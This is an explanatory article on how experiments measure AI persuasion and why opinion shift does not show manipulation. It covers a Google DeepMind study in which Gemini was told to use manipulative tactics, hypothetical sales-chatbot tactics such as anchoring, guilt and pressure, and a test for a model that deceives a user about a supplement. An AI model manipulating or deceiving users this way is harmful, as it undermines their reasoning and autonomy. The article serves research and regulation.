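# Opinion Change and Manipulation in Studies of AI Persuasion

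## How a persuasion experiment works, and why its result is not a measure of manipulation

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of the systems involved are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can hold a conversation in ordinary language. Political campaigns, advertisers and fraudsters could use them to change minds cheaply, and so could people who pay a diet coach or tutor to push them. However, Jones and Bergen (2024), in a review of the early evidence titled *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, take seriously the possibility that LLMs add very little, since human persuaders have had a long time to refine their methods and messages on opposite sides of a question may cancel out.

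Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion through experiments, most of which measure opinion shift. This is the change in a person's stated view after contact with a persuader, compared with a control group, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The measure is useful, but it is a poor way to tell whether AI systems manipulate people, which companies and regulators also want to know.

### From two survey answers to an average effect

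Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot can win people over to a new tax. She recruits participants online and asks each of them to rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer then sends each person, at random, either to a conversation with the chatbot, which has instructions to argue for the tax, or to a control task such as reading a short text. Afterwards she asks the same question again. With eight participants, and invented scores, the results might look like this:

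| Person | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chatbot | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| B | Chatbot | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| C | Chatbot | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| D | Chatbot | 63 | 67 | +4 |
| E | Control | 45 | 47 | +2 |
| F | Control | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| G | Control | 35 | 40 | +5 |
| H | Control | 58 | 60 | +2 |

The chatbot group ends at an average of 56 and the control group at 49, so the estimated effect of the conversation is 56 − 49 = 7 points. The researcher could also compare the changes: the chatbot group moved 9 points on average and the control group 2, and 9 − 2 is again 7. The two methods agree exactly because both groups started at 47; in real data they differ a little. Answers drift when people answer the same question twice or guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and without a control group she would attribute that drift, here 2 points, to the chatbot.

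She wants to estimate the average treatment effect. Every participant has two possible final scores: Y(1), the score they would give after the conversation, and Y(0), the score they would give after the control task. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person does only one of the two. But she can estimate the average effect across everyone, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], because random assignment means that, apart from the conversation, the groups differ only by chance.

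The researcher could estimate the effect from the final scores alone, but asking for people's opinions at the start as well helps, mainly by making the estimate more precise. The standard error (roughly, how much the estimate would vary if she repeated the study with new people) is about 6.3 points when she compares final scores and about 2.9 when she compares changes. Subtracting the first answers removes much of the disagreement that existed before the study.

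The 7-point effect is an average for a group. Person C moved 15 points, but might have moved 5, or the same 15, after the control task, and the experiment can't show which. The researcher can therefore claim that the conversation raised average support by 7 points, but not that it changed C's mind. This limit seldom matters to someone who wants to know how effective a message is, but it matters for the claim that the chatbot manipulated C, because that claim is about one person.

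### What one large study measured

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments of this kind at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They tested the Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements, and rated their starting view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then split participants about equally among three conditions. In two of them, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one of these conditions. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Participants in the third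 condition turned over information cards and had no conversation.

Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could offer to sign a petition and could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group the researchers had invented. These tasks add useful evidence because participants give up nothing when they report a view by moving a slider.

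The control group read cards that also leaned to one side, so the experiments compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. In the health experiments, people who talked to the model without the tactics were *less* likely to strengthen the view they already leaned towards than people who read the cards. The model may still have affected them, but there was no group that neither talked nor read, so we can't tell.

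The other choice is how to measure the change. Akbulut and colleagues counted two events instead of comparing average scores: a "flip", where someone who began on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal crossed over, and a "strengthening", where someone already neutral or on the goal's side moved further toward the goal. In the invented table, person A flips by moving 12 points, while person C moves 15 points, the most of anyone, but does not flip because 45 is still below 50. The researchers then compared conditions with odds ratios. If 40 people in 100 flip after a conversation and 25 in 100 after cards, the odds are 40/60 and 25/75, so the odds ratio is 2; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio therefore cannot be compared directly with a shift in points from another study.

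Although they had set out to evaluate harmful manipulation, they named this measure "persuasive efficacy", and explained in a footnote that people may have changed their views in response to ordinary persuasion as well as manipulative tactics. To measure manipulation, they separately counted the manipulative tactics in the model's messages.

### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

The distinction behind that footnote comes from earlier work by an overlapping team. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, start from influence in general, which includes coercion (threats and irresistible incentives) and exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances). They define persuasion as influence on belief or action that the target can at least in theory resist. Some philosophers use the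 word more narrowly, for respectable methods only, but the broad use is more practical in experiments because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix methods.

Persuasion includes two kinds of influence. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the person can examine and reject. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. A chatbot that lists the measured side effects of a medicine is using rational persuasion, while one that hints that only a bad parent would hesitate to give it is using manipulation, even if it says nothing false.

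El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion and manipulation in numbered clauses. The first clause, which is the same in both definitions, requires that the model's output be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The later clauses differ on the means used and how those means affect the person's reasoning. An opinion shift is evidence only about the first clause, so even a large shift across many participants does not show whether the model used rational persuasion or manipulation.

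Jones and Bergen define manipulation a little differently, as necessarily covert. They say a rationally persuaded person understands how and why her beliefs changed and can endorse the result, whereas a manipulated person who works out what happened feels "played". Philosophers disagree about whether secrecy, trickery or pressure is essential to manipulation. As a working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses, misleads or pressures a person's reasoning.

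An experiment may not be able to separate manipulation from rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen think there may often be no bright line at all, for instance where a speaker picks only the facts that suit the case. This is a problem for persuasion experiments, because a model instructed to argue one side will normally select facts in this way. Some cases are still clear, and a researcher with a transcript could label the coach's medical evidence and shaming separately. Few researchers had tried this kind of labelling. In a doctoral research plan, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, Kong (2025) found no existing dataset in which people had labelled persuasive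 messages as rational or manipulative.

### Process harm and outcome harm

The distinction matters morally because persuasion can harm people in two ways, which El-Sayed and colleagues call outcome harm and process harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. Process harm comes from the means of persuasion. Someone who exploits another person's biases or bypasses their judgement damages their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever the outcome.

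Outcome harm and process harm can occur separately. An AI system might give someone excellent reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder, which would be outcome harm without process harm. Conversely, a chatbot might frighten a smoker into quitting with invented statistics, which would wrong the smoker even though it improved their health. Philosophers usually call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning one that counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it. Akbulut and colleagues go further and hold that an attempt at manipulation can harm its target even when it changes nothing.

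An experiment that measures only opinion shift therefore doesn't measure process harm. A study might find a 15-point shift without any process harm, or a lot of process harm without any shift. Opinion shift doesn't measure outcome harm either. Whether a new opinion is bad for the person who holds it, or for anyone else, depends on facts that participants' slider ratings don't capture, and ethics committees rightly stop researchers from doing participants real damage to find out. For these reasons, Akbulut and colleagues call belief and behaviour change a "proxy" for outcome harm, and the funds and supplements in their experiments were fictitious.

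In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues argued that efforts to reduce harm from AI persuasion had concentrated on outcomes. They cited the content policies of AI companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which forbid, for example, text that encourages self-harm. Such rules apply regardless of the method of persuasion. They work well when everyone can see in advance that the outcome is bad, but much less well when the same advice helps one person and hurts another, as when a chatbot persuades its users to count calories and some of them are already underweight.

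So they proposed to concentrate on process, partly because companies had neglected it and partly because a conversation with an LLM gives manipulation more room: the system can adjust to each reply and can move someone in steps too small to notice. They also expected people to agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that any given outcome is, and expected fewer confounding causes to untangle. They argued that reducing process harm would reduce outcome harm too, since people choose worse when something has interfered with their judgement. This last argument is an empirical prediction, and the early evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often their model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their views or acted. The expectation of agreement also seems a bit optimistic, since people can agree that manipulation is wrong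 while disagreeing about what it is.

On their account, technical language that the reader cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion, however sound the argument, and is closer to manipulation in disguise. This makes measurement even harder, because whether a message engages someone's reason depends partly on the reader, and a transcript alone will not always show whether it did.

### Who relies on the measurements

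Companies and regulators have written manipulation into their rules. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it to its safety policy in September 2025. Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), reported this as a category for "persuasiveness", which suggests how easily the two terms are confused. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1" if its manipulative capabilities would let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company labels the level exploratory. In the EU, signatories to the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess their most capable models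 for four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These are harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Article 5 of the AI Act is binding law, but its ban on manipulation applies only if all its conditions are met. The AI system must use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, has that wording as of 30 July 2026, and the amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) added new bans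 to the article without changing this one.

A randomised experiment is well suited to testing some of this language. Comparison with a control group can show whether people, on average, made "a decision they would not otherwise have taken", and Akbulut and colleagues set out to measure the changes in belief and behaviour in Google DeepMind's threshold. But the comparison does not show whether the influence was "manipulative" or "impairing". Even if a well-run study found a shift of 7 points, or of 20, the researchers would need other evidence before they could say that the model had manipulated anyone.

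## What each philosophical account would require an experiment to observe

The other evidence researchers would need depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his suggestion, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her judgement or warn her that he will sulk. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation, but they have little in common. Some are secret and others quite open, and some mislead Tonya while others only wear her down.

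Philosophers have usually looked for a definition that covers all forms of manipulation. Under each definition, a different observation would settle whether a chatbot had manipulated someone. To compare the definitions, suppose a company instructs a chatbot to sell a sleep supplement, and a customer called Ana is undecided about buying it.

### Bypassing reason

Many writers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. The standard example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes up too briefly for Ana to notice and she buys the supplement without having thought about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly isn't that powerful. The bigger problem is that none of Irving's tactics bypasses the target's reason. Tonya still deliberates when he nags her, and Ana has to read the chatbot's messages and decide what to make of them.

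A less demanding account of manipulation counts every non-rational influence, meaning any influence that works other than by giving reasons. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, objects that this includes far too much. People smile at clerks and dress well for job interviews, and nobody normally calls that manipulative. Delivery even affects what a sentence means, since "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer. If every effect of delivery bypassed reason, all speech would be manipulation.

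Non-rational influence is fairly easy to measure. An experimenter gives every customer the same evidence about the supplement, makes the chatbot warm with half of them and neutral with the rest, and compares how far the two groups' opinions shift. The difference is the effect of the warmth, but the warmth may be as innocent as the smile, so the effect isn't a measure of manipulation. Separating evidence from other influences may also be artificial. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen 2025), the next chapter of the book, describes argument and other kinds of influence as so interwoven that they are often two aspects of the same thing.

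### Covert influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, someone manipulates Ana if they intentionally and covertly influence her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. For example, the chatbot might mention a $90 version of the supplement before the $40 one. The $90 price works as an anchor, a reference point that pulls later judgements towards it, and Ana finds $40 cheap without knowing why.

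However, people also manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt-tripper has probably tried to hide the tactic and failed. In their view, the attempt at secrecy is central, although strictly the manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. Their reply is plausible for some guilt trips, but not for nagging, which nobody tries to hide. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have suggested that manipulators hide the intention behind their influence, but the teenager's intention is not hidden either.

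To test this account, an experimenter has to find out what Ana noticed. Asking whether she felt influenced isn't enough, because she may know that the chatbot is selling something and still miss the anchor. The definition also covers what she could easily have noticed, so the experimenter might show her the transcript and ask her to work out why $40 seemed cheap.

It also matters whether the researcher is looking for a hidden technique or a hidden intention. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, hid the model's goal even in the condition where they told it not to deceive. If a hidden intention is enough for manipulation, that condition is not purely rational persuasion.

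### Trickery

Other philosophers model manipulation on deception but widen it to include inducing misplaced emotions and directing attention to the wrong thing. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The favourite example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello false beliefs and makes him jealous without cause. The chatbot would do something similar if it made Ana terrified of one bad night's sleep.

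An experimenter would therefore check what Ana believes and feels after the conversation. Ana's factual beliefs can be compared with the facts, which is easiest if the experimenter has invented the supplement and decided what it does. It is harder to say how much fear is the right amount, and for a proposed tax there may be no agreed answer to compare Ana's opinion with.

An experimenter also has to choose a standard for what counts as faulty. Noggle's early account and a similar one by Claudia Mills use the influencer's own standard, whereas Jason Hanna prefers an objective one. A salesman who sincerely repeats a false claim manipulates his customers on Hanna's account but not on Mills's.

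In Cohen's best case against the trickery account, Gabby doesn't mind whether she ends up with option A or option D, but Daphne stands to gain from D. Daphne gives Gabby reasonable arguments for B, waits until C seems a natural next step, and later argues her into D in the same way. Gabby makes no errors, and she was content with D from the start, yet Daphne has steered her through a plan Gabby knew nothing about. El-Sayed and colleagues worried about this kind of gradual influence in long conversations with LLMs. An experimenter who checked only Gabby's final beliefs would find nothing wrong.

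### Pressure and mistakes

Nagging and emotional blackmail fit better with the idea that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but agrees because refusing would be awkward. The chatbot could press Ana similarly, by asking repeatedly or telling her how disappointed it would be if she refused.

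On this account, the experimenter has to observe the penalty the influencer imposes for refusing, some of which will be visible in the transcript. The experimenter could also have Ana answer once where the chatbot can see her reply and once in private. If Ana agrees in front of the chatbot but refuses in private, she was probably yielding to pressure. But an anonymous participant has almost nothing to lose by disappointing a chatbot, so a short online study could badly underestimate the pressure on someone who talks to the same companion app every evening.

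The anchor price, however, puts no pressure on Ana. Most defenders of the pressure account accept this, and claim only that pressure is sufficient to make an influence manipulative. So an experimenter can treat pressure as evidence of manipulation, but can't rule out manipulation just because pressure is absent.

The strength of the pressure does not reliably distinguish manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them for his own amusement. The offer may be much harder to resist, yet people normally call the threat coercion and the offer, at worst, manipulation. Context also matters. Depending on the couple, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" may be honest information, manipulative pressure or a coercive threat.

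In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that all manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Ana might decide that she doesn't need the supplement and then buy it just to end the conversation. An experimenter could look for this by asking her privately, immediately before she chooses, which option she thinks best. If she then chose a different option, that would be a sign of akrasia.

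Cohen replies with the example of a couple who disagree about whether to go on a camping trip. One of them asks the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and the children cheer. The other parent now correctly judges that it is better to go than to disappoint them. This looks like manipulation, but the second parent's judgement and choice agree, so the experimenter's test would not detect it. Noggle acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

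### Failing to track reasons

Moti Gorin shifted attention to the link between an influence and the reasons for doing what the influencer wants, because people can be manipulated even when they reason perfectly well. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God, and his cousin James stands to inherit his money. James finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them to Jacques so that Jacques will kill himself. James manipulates Jacques without bypassing or damaging his reasoning.

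In Gorin's definition, as Cohen reports it, an influencer manipulates someone into an action by influencing them deliberately and without coercion, when at least one of these is true:

- the influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason for the action;
- the influencer believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by that reason;
- the target's sufficient reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless deliberately leads the target to act on some other reason;
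- the influencer uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons.

Most of this concerns the influencer's beliefs and motives, which Ana's answers cannot reveal. But an experimenter can test whether a means of influence tracks reasons by varying the quality of the reasons and keeping the method the same. Suppose the chatbot uses the same sales technique for two supplements, one with strong evidence behind it and one with weak evidence. The difference between the average shifts towards buying each supplement shows how much the quality of the reasons mattered. If the average shift is 10 points for the well-supported supplement and 9 for the other, the technique works almost as well without good reasons. If the shifts are 10 and 2, the technique depends heavily on good reasons.

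A small difference is ambiguous, because customers may be bad at judging evidence about supplements, in which case even an honest presentation would score poorly. The difference is also an average, so it does not show what happened to Ana, but this matters less here because Gorin's definition depends on whether the means are reliable in general.

Cohen objects that much harmless influence fails the reliability test. A friendly pat on the shoulder can encourage a colleague whether or not she has reason to feel encouraged. Another of his cases suggests that researchers should pay attention to who starts the conversation. David knows that a party will be full of useful contacts for Dina, and he also hopes she will bring a friend he is attracted to. Cohen thinks David can mention the contacts without manipulating Dina if she asks him whether to go, but that the case is different if David approaches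 her, knowing that she is interested in him. Gorin's definition does not explain why it should matter who starts the conversation, yet it may matter a great deal for chatbots, since some answer questions and others give unrequested advice. Participants in persuasion experiments fall in between, because they agreed to a conversation but did not ask for the advice.

On Massimo Renzo's related account, the manipulator uses the target's own capacity to respond to reasons to make her do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the supplement would help Ana, but she buys it because the chatbot flattered her. An experimenter who checked only whether she had made a good purchase would see no problem, so the experimenter would also need to find out why Ana bought it. That requires settling what counts as a reason. Ana may have a reason to buy given what she believes but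 none given the facts, and the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved difficulty for the whole approach.

### Carelessness about reasons

Michael Klenk's 2022 account is about the influencer's attitude. He thinks that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals to the target any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. For example, a company might test a thousand sales messages and keep the ones that sell most, without checking which of them inform customers. Similarly, *Interpersonal Manipulation* locates manipulation in the manipulator's reasons for choosing a means of influence and treats any faulty state of mind that results as a side effect.

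An experimenter would need to look at how the influencer chose the method. For the chatbot, this means its instructions, what its developers trained it to achieve, and any checks they made on its tactics. Ana's own beliefs matter much less. If the company optimised the chatbot only for sales, the company was careless even in a conversation where Ana happened to receive excellent evidence, though it is a bit strange to say that it manipulated her in that conversation.

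Cohen also gives an example of apparent manipulation without carelessness. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice because it is excellent, and he intends to follow the same advice himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans from her. Cohen calls this manipulative. Others may think that Michael is protecting Rachel's reasoning from a quirk that would distort it, in which case the example does little to undermine Klenk's account.

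### From accounts to observations

The table sets out what each account would require of an experiment on Ana and the chatbot.

| Account | What the experimenter must observe | How she might observe it | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Whether the influence worked without the target weighing reasons | Same evidence, different delivery | A smile, or smart clothes at an interview |
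| Covert influence | The target's awareness, and how easily she could have become aware | Questions about what swayed her; a second look at the transcript | Open nagging and guilt trips |
| Trickery | The truth of her beliefs and the fitness of her emotions and attention | Answers checked against known facts | Daphne's gradual plan |
| Pressure | The cost imposed for refusing | Transcript; public and private answers | An anchor price |
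| Induced mistakes | Faulty mental states, or choices against her own judgement | Fact checks; a private judgement just before the choice | The camping trip |
| Failure to track reasons | Sensitivity to the quality of reasons; the influencer's aims | Same technique, strong and weak evidence; instructions to the model | A pat on the shoulder |
| Carelessness | Whether the influencer cared if the method revealed reasons | Instructions, training goals and checks on tactics | Michael's advice to Rachel |

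None of these observations is an opinion shift, though some of the tests use one. The observations also come from different sources. Ana can describe what she noticed, but only the developers know how they trained the chatbot, and an outside researcher may not be able to find out.

The same conversation can count as manipulation on some accounts and not on others. Suppose the chatbot anchors Ana on the $90 price, says nothing false and accepts her first answer. It has manipulated her if manipulation is covert influence, but not if manipulation requires pressure. Philosophers who define manipulation as trickery could disagree about whether her sense that $40 is cheap is a faulty state of mind.

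### Accounts that depend on the outcome

*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes process-based, outcome-based and norm-based views of manipulation. Researchers who want to study process harm could rely on transcripts alone for accounts that concern only the means of influence. But several of the accounts above depend at least partly on how things turn out for the target, so applying them also requires observing outcomes.

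Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells one customer that a supplement will help her fall asleep ten minutes sooner. It tells another customer the same thing, word for word, about a different supplement, for which the claim is false. Both customers' opinions shift by the same amount. On objective versions of the trickery account, only the second customer can be a victim of trickery, because only the second customer's belief is false. A complete transcript would not be enough to tell the cases apart, because the difference lies in the supplements.

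Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition adds the target's interests. She holds that manipulation makes a person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or probably in the present context, against that person's self-interest. To apply this definition, an experimenter would need some idea of what is good for the target, which is close to measuring outcome harm.

Researchers who judge outcomes also risk treating their own disagreement with a participant's choice as evidence of manipulation. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called many ordinary sales practices manipulative, and the critic Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. Her criticism applies to an experimenter who thinks supplements are a waste of money and therefore counts every purchase as a mistake. The experimenter could instead ask what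 Ana would conclude with more information and time to think, but would still have to decide how much of each is enough.

Cohen argues that neither process nor outcome can identify manipulation by itself. Someone can present a valid formal proof, expecting that the listener will not follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so. The proof is valid, but the speaker is exploiting the listener's embarrassment. Someone can also make a friend feel fitting guilt about a real wrong and still rub it in manipulatively. Cohen also rejects a definition that requires both a bad process and a bad outcome, because it would exclude too many clear cases of manipulation.

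### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Gorin's, Klenk's and Mills's accounts all refer to what an influencer believes or cares about, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot believes or cares about anything. Jongepier and Klenk separate two requirements that philosophers have placed on manipulators. The general requirement is that the manipulator can form intentions, and the specific requirement is that it has an intention with a particular content, such as getting the target to violate a norm of belief.

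Marcia Baron supports the general requirement of intention by pointing out that it sounds odd to apologise for having manipulated someone without realising it, because people normally assume that manipulators act intentionally. But she thinks a person can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how, even if they are unaware of this aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

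The problem is more acute with software. An algorithm might try out thousands of notifications, keep those that bring people back to an app, and settle on messages that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen them. Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors hold that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense than people do.

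*Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post, presents a view of manipulation that it calls "intention-free" and admits that the view needs some repair. In its problem case, another person sets off a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. A definition without intentions therefore needs some other way to exclude Daniel's case while including the algorithm.

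Klenk's account is easier to apply to a system that may have no intentions. An algorithm that selects messages only by their results takes no account of whether they reveal reasons, and this is enough for manipulation if carelessness does not require a mind. Someone who thinks it does could blame the designers for taking too little care. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the target and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. Technology can make injustice possible, so a person can be a victim of manipulation by technology whether or not the technology has intentions.

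Experimenters can often avoid this dispute because most persuasion experiments involve a human with a clear intention. A researcher who instructs a model to use guilt intends that tactic. If she tells the model only to be persuasive and it uses guilt, she did not intend the tactic, and the dispute affects whether she should call the result manipulation, manipulation-like influence or a failure of care by the developers. Her observations of Ana's awareness and beliefs are the same whichever description she chooses.

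The requirement that manipulators know their reasons are bad is harder to avoid, because an experimenter then needs evidence about what the model "knows". Suppose a model with a sales goal tells Ana that a supplement works. The experimenter could ask the same model whether it works in a separate conversation with no sales goal. If the model answers no there, it can evidently produce the correct answer but did not give it to Ana. This is some evidence of deception, but it does not show that the model is hiding a belief.

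### Measuring features without a definition

All of these accounts have counterexamples, and some philosophers have concluded that the search for a definition is a mistake. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" is connected with features such as deception, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that no single feature is necessary and none on her list is sufficient. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, the third chapter of his book, develops this idea by treating manipulation as a cluster concept. Members of a cluster resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, without sharing any one trait. He gives ten criteria:

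- the kind of intention;
- the intensity of the intention;
- getting into the target's head;
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability;
- bypassing or subverting rational control;
- lack of transparency;
- the effect on the target;
- whether the influence is for the influencer's sake;
- making the target a pawn in the influencer's plan;
- how little influence one would normally expect in the situation.

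The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case, and there is no sharp boundary where manipulation begins.

If Cohen is right, an experiment should produce a profile of features instead of a yes or no on whether manipulation occurred. Suppose three chatbots each move customers by 7 points. The profile would record high pressure and no concealment for one that nags openly, low pressure and concealment for one that uses an anchor price, and false beliefs for one that invents a clinical trial. The researcher could report all of this without first deciding which chatbots manipulated anyone.

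Cohen's account gives little support for adding up the features into a manipulation score. He thinks people recognise by a kind of perception which combinations of criteria count as manipulation, so six criteria in one combination might be less manipulative than four in another. Human judges are therefore important, and they may well disagree. Jongepier and Klenk point out that intuitions about manipulation may vary between places and periods, and that philosophers' examples may reflect the intuitions of people in rich Western societies. Researchers normally treat disagreement between coders as measurement error to reduce. But because manipulation has no sharp boundary, some of the disagreement may correctly show that a case is borderline, and researchers should report it.

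Other sceptics are more practical. In later work, Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation; when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. On her view, a researcher should look for particular wrongs in the chatbot's conduct. The difficulty is that defenders of this view must show that every wrongful case infringes a right that people have independent reason to accept.

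Both approaches favour recording and evaluating the features separately, and doing the same for their effects. Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of online manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions. A reply to them, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be the target of manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can establish a loss of autonomy. A researcher who finds that the chatbot used an anchor price should therefore not assume that Ana has lost any control over her decisions.

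Courts and regulators need more than a profile, since they have to decide whether a company broke a rule. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) agrees that no single definition covers every case, but offers a working definition of manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He also proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms governments should regulate. The experimenter could then report how much the chatbot concealed, what Ana came to believe and what she would have lost by refusing, and leave lawmakers to decide how much of each to allow.

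## Experiments that measure only how far opinions move

Few researchers have recorded a profile of that kind, and most report only how far the average opinion moved. Their experiments have become much larger and more careful since 2023, and the best now involve real money and follow up with participants months later.

### AI against ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people in the US for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue, and participants rated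 their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with the personal facts did best. The odds that participants reported greater agreement with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 26% to 161%. The researchers also reported that, leaving ties aside, personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, which is the same result converted from odds to a percentage (1.81/2.81). A simpler analysis put the advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Neither GPT-4 without the facts nor people with them differed detectably from the human baseline.

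The researchers also claimed at first that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive than it was without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The personalised version's odds were still 49% higher than the ordinary version's, but the interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the experiment does not settle whether personalisation helped.

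No group skipped the debate, so these figures only compare one opponent with another. In absolute terms, participants in every condition except personalised GPT-4 tended to move away from their opponent, towards the side they had argued for. Part of personalised GPT-4's advantage was therefore that its opponents didn't make this shift. The other participants may have partly talked themselves into the position the researchers gave them.

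Other comparisons have had different results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the GPT-4 debates, with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders. It put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers), with a small correction for sample size. The combined *g* was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, this is a half-point advantage for the LLMs, which is indistinguishable from none.

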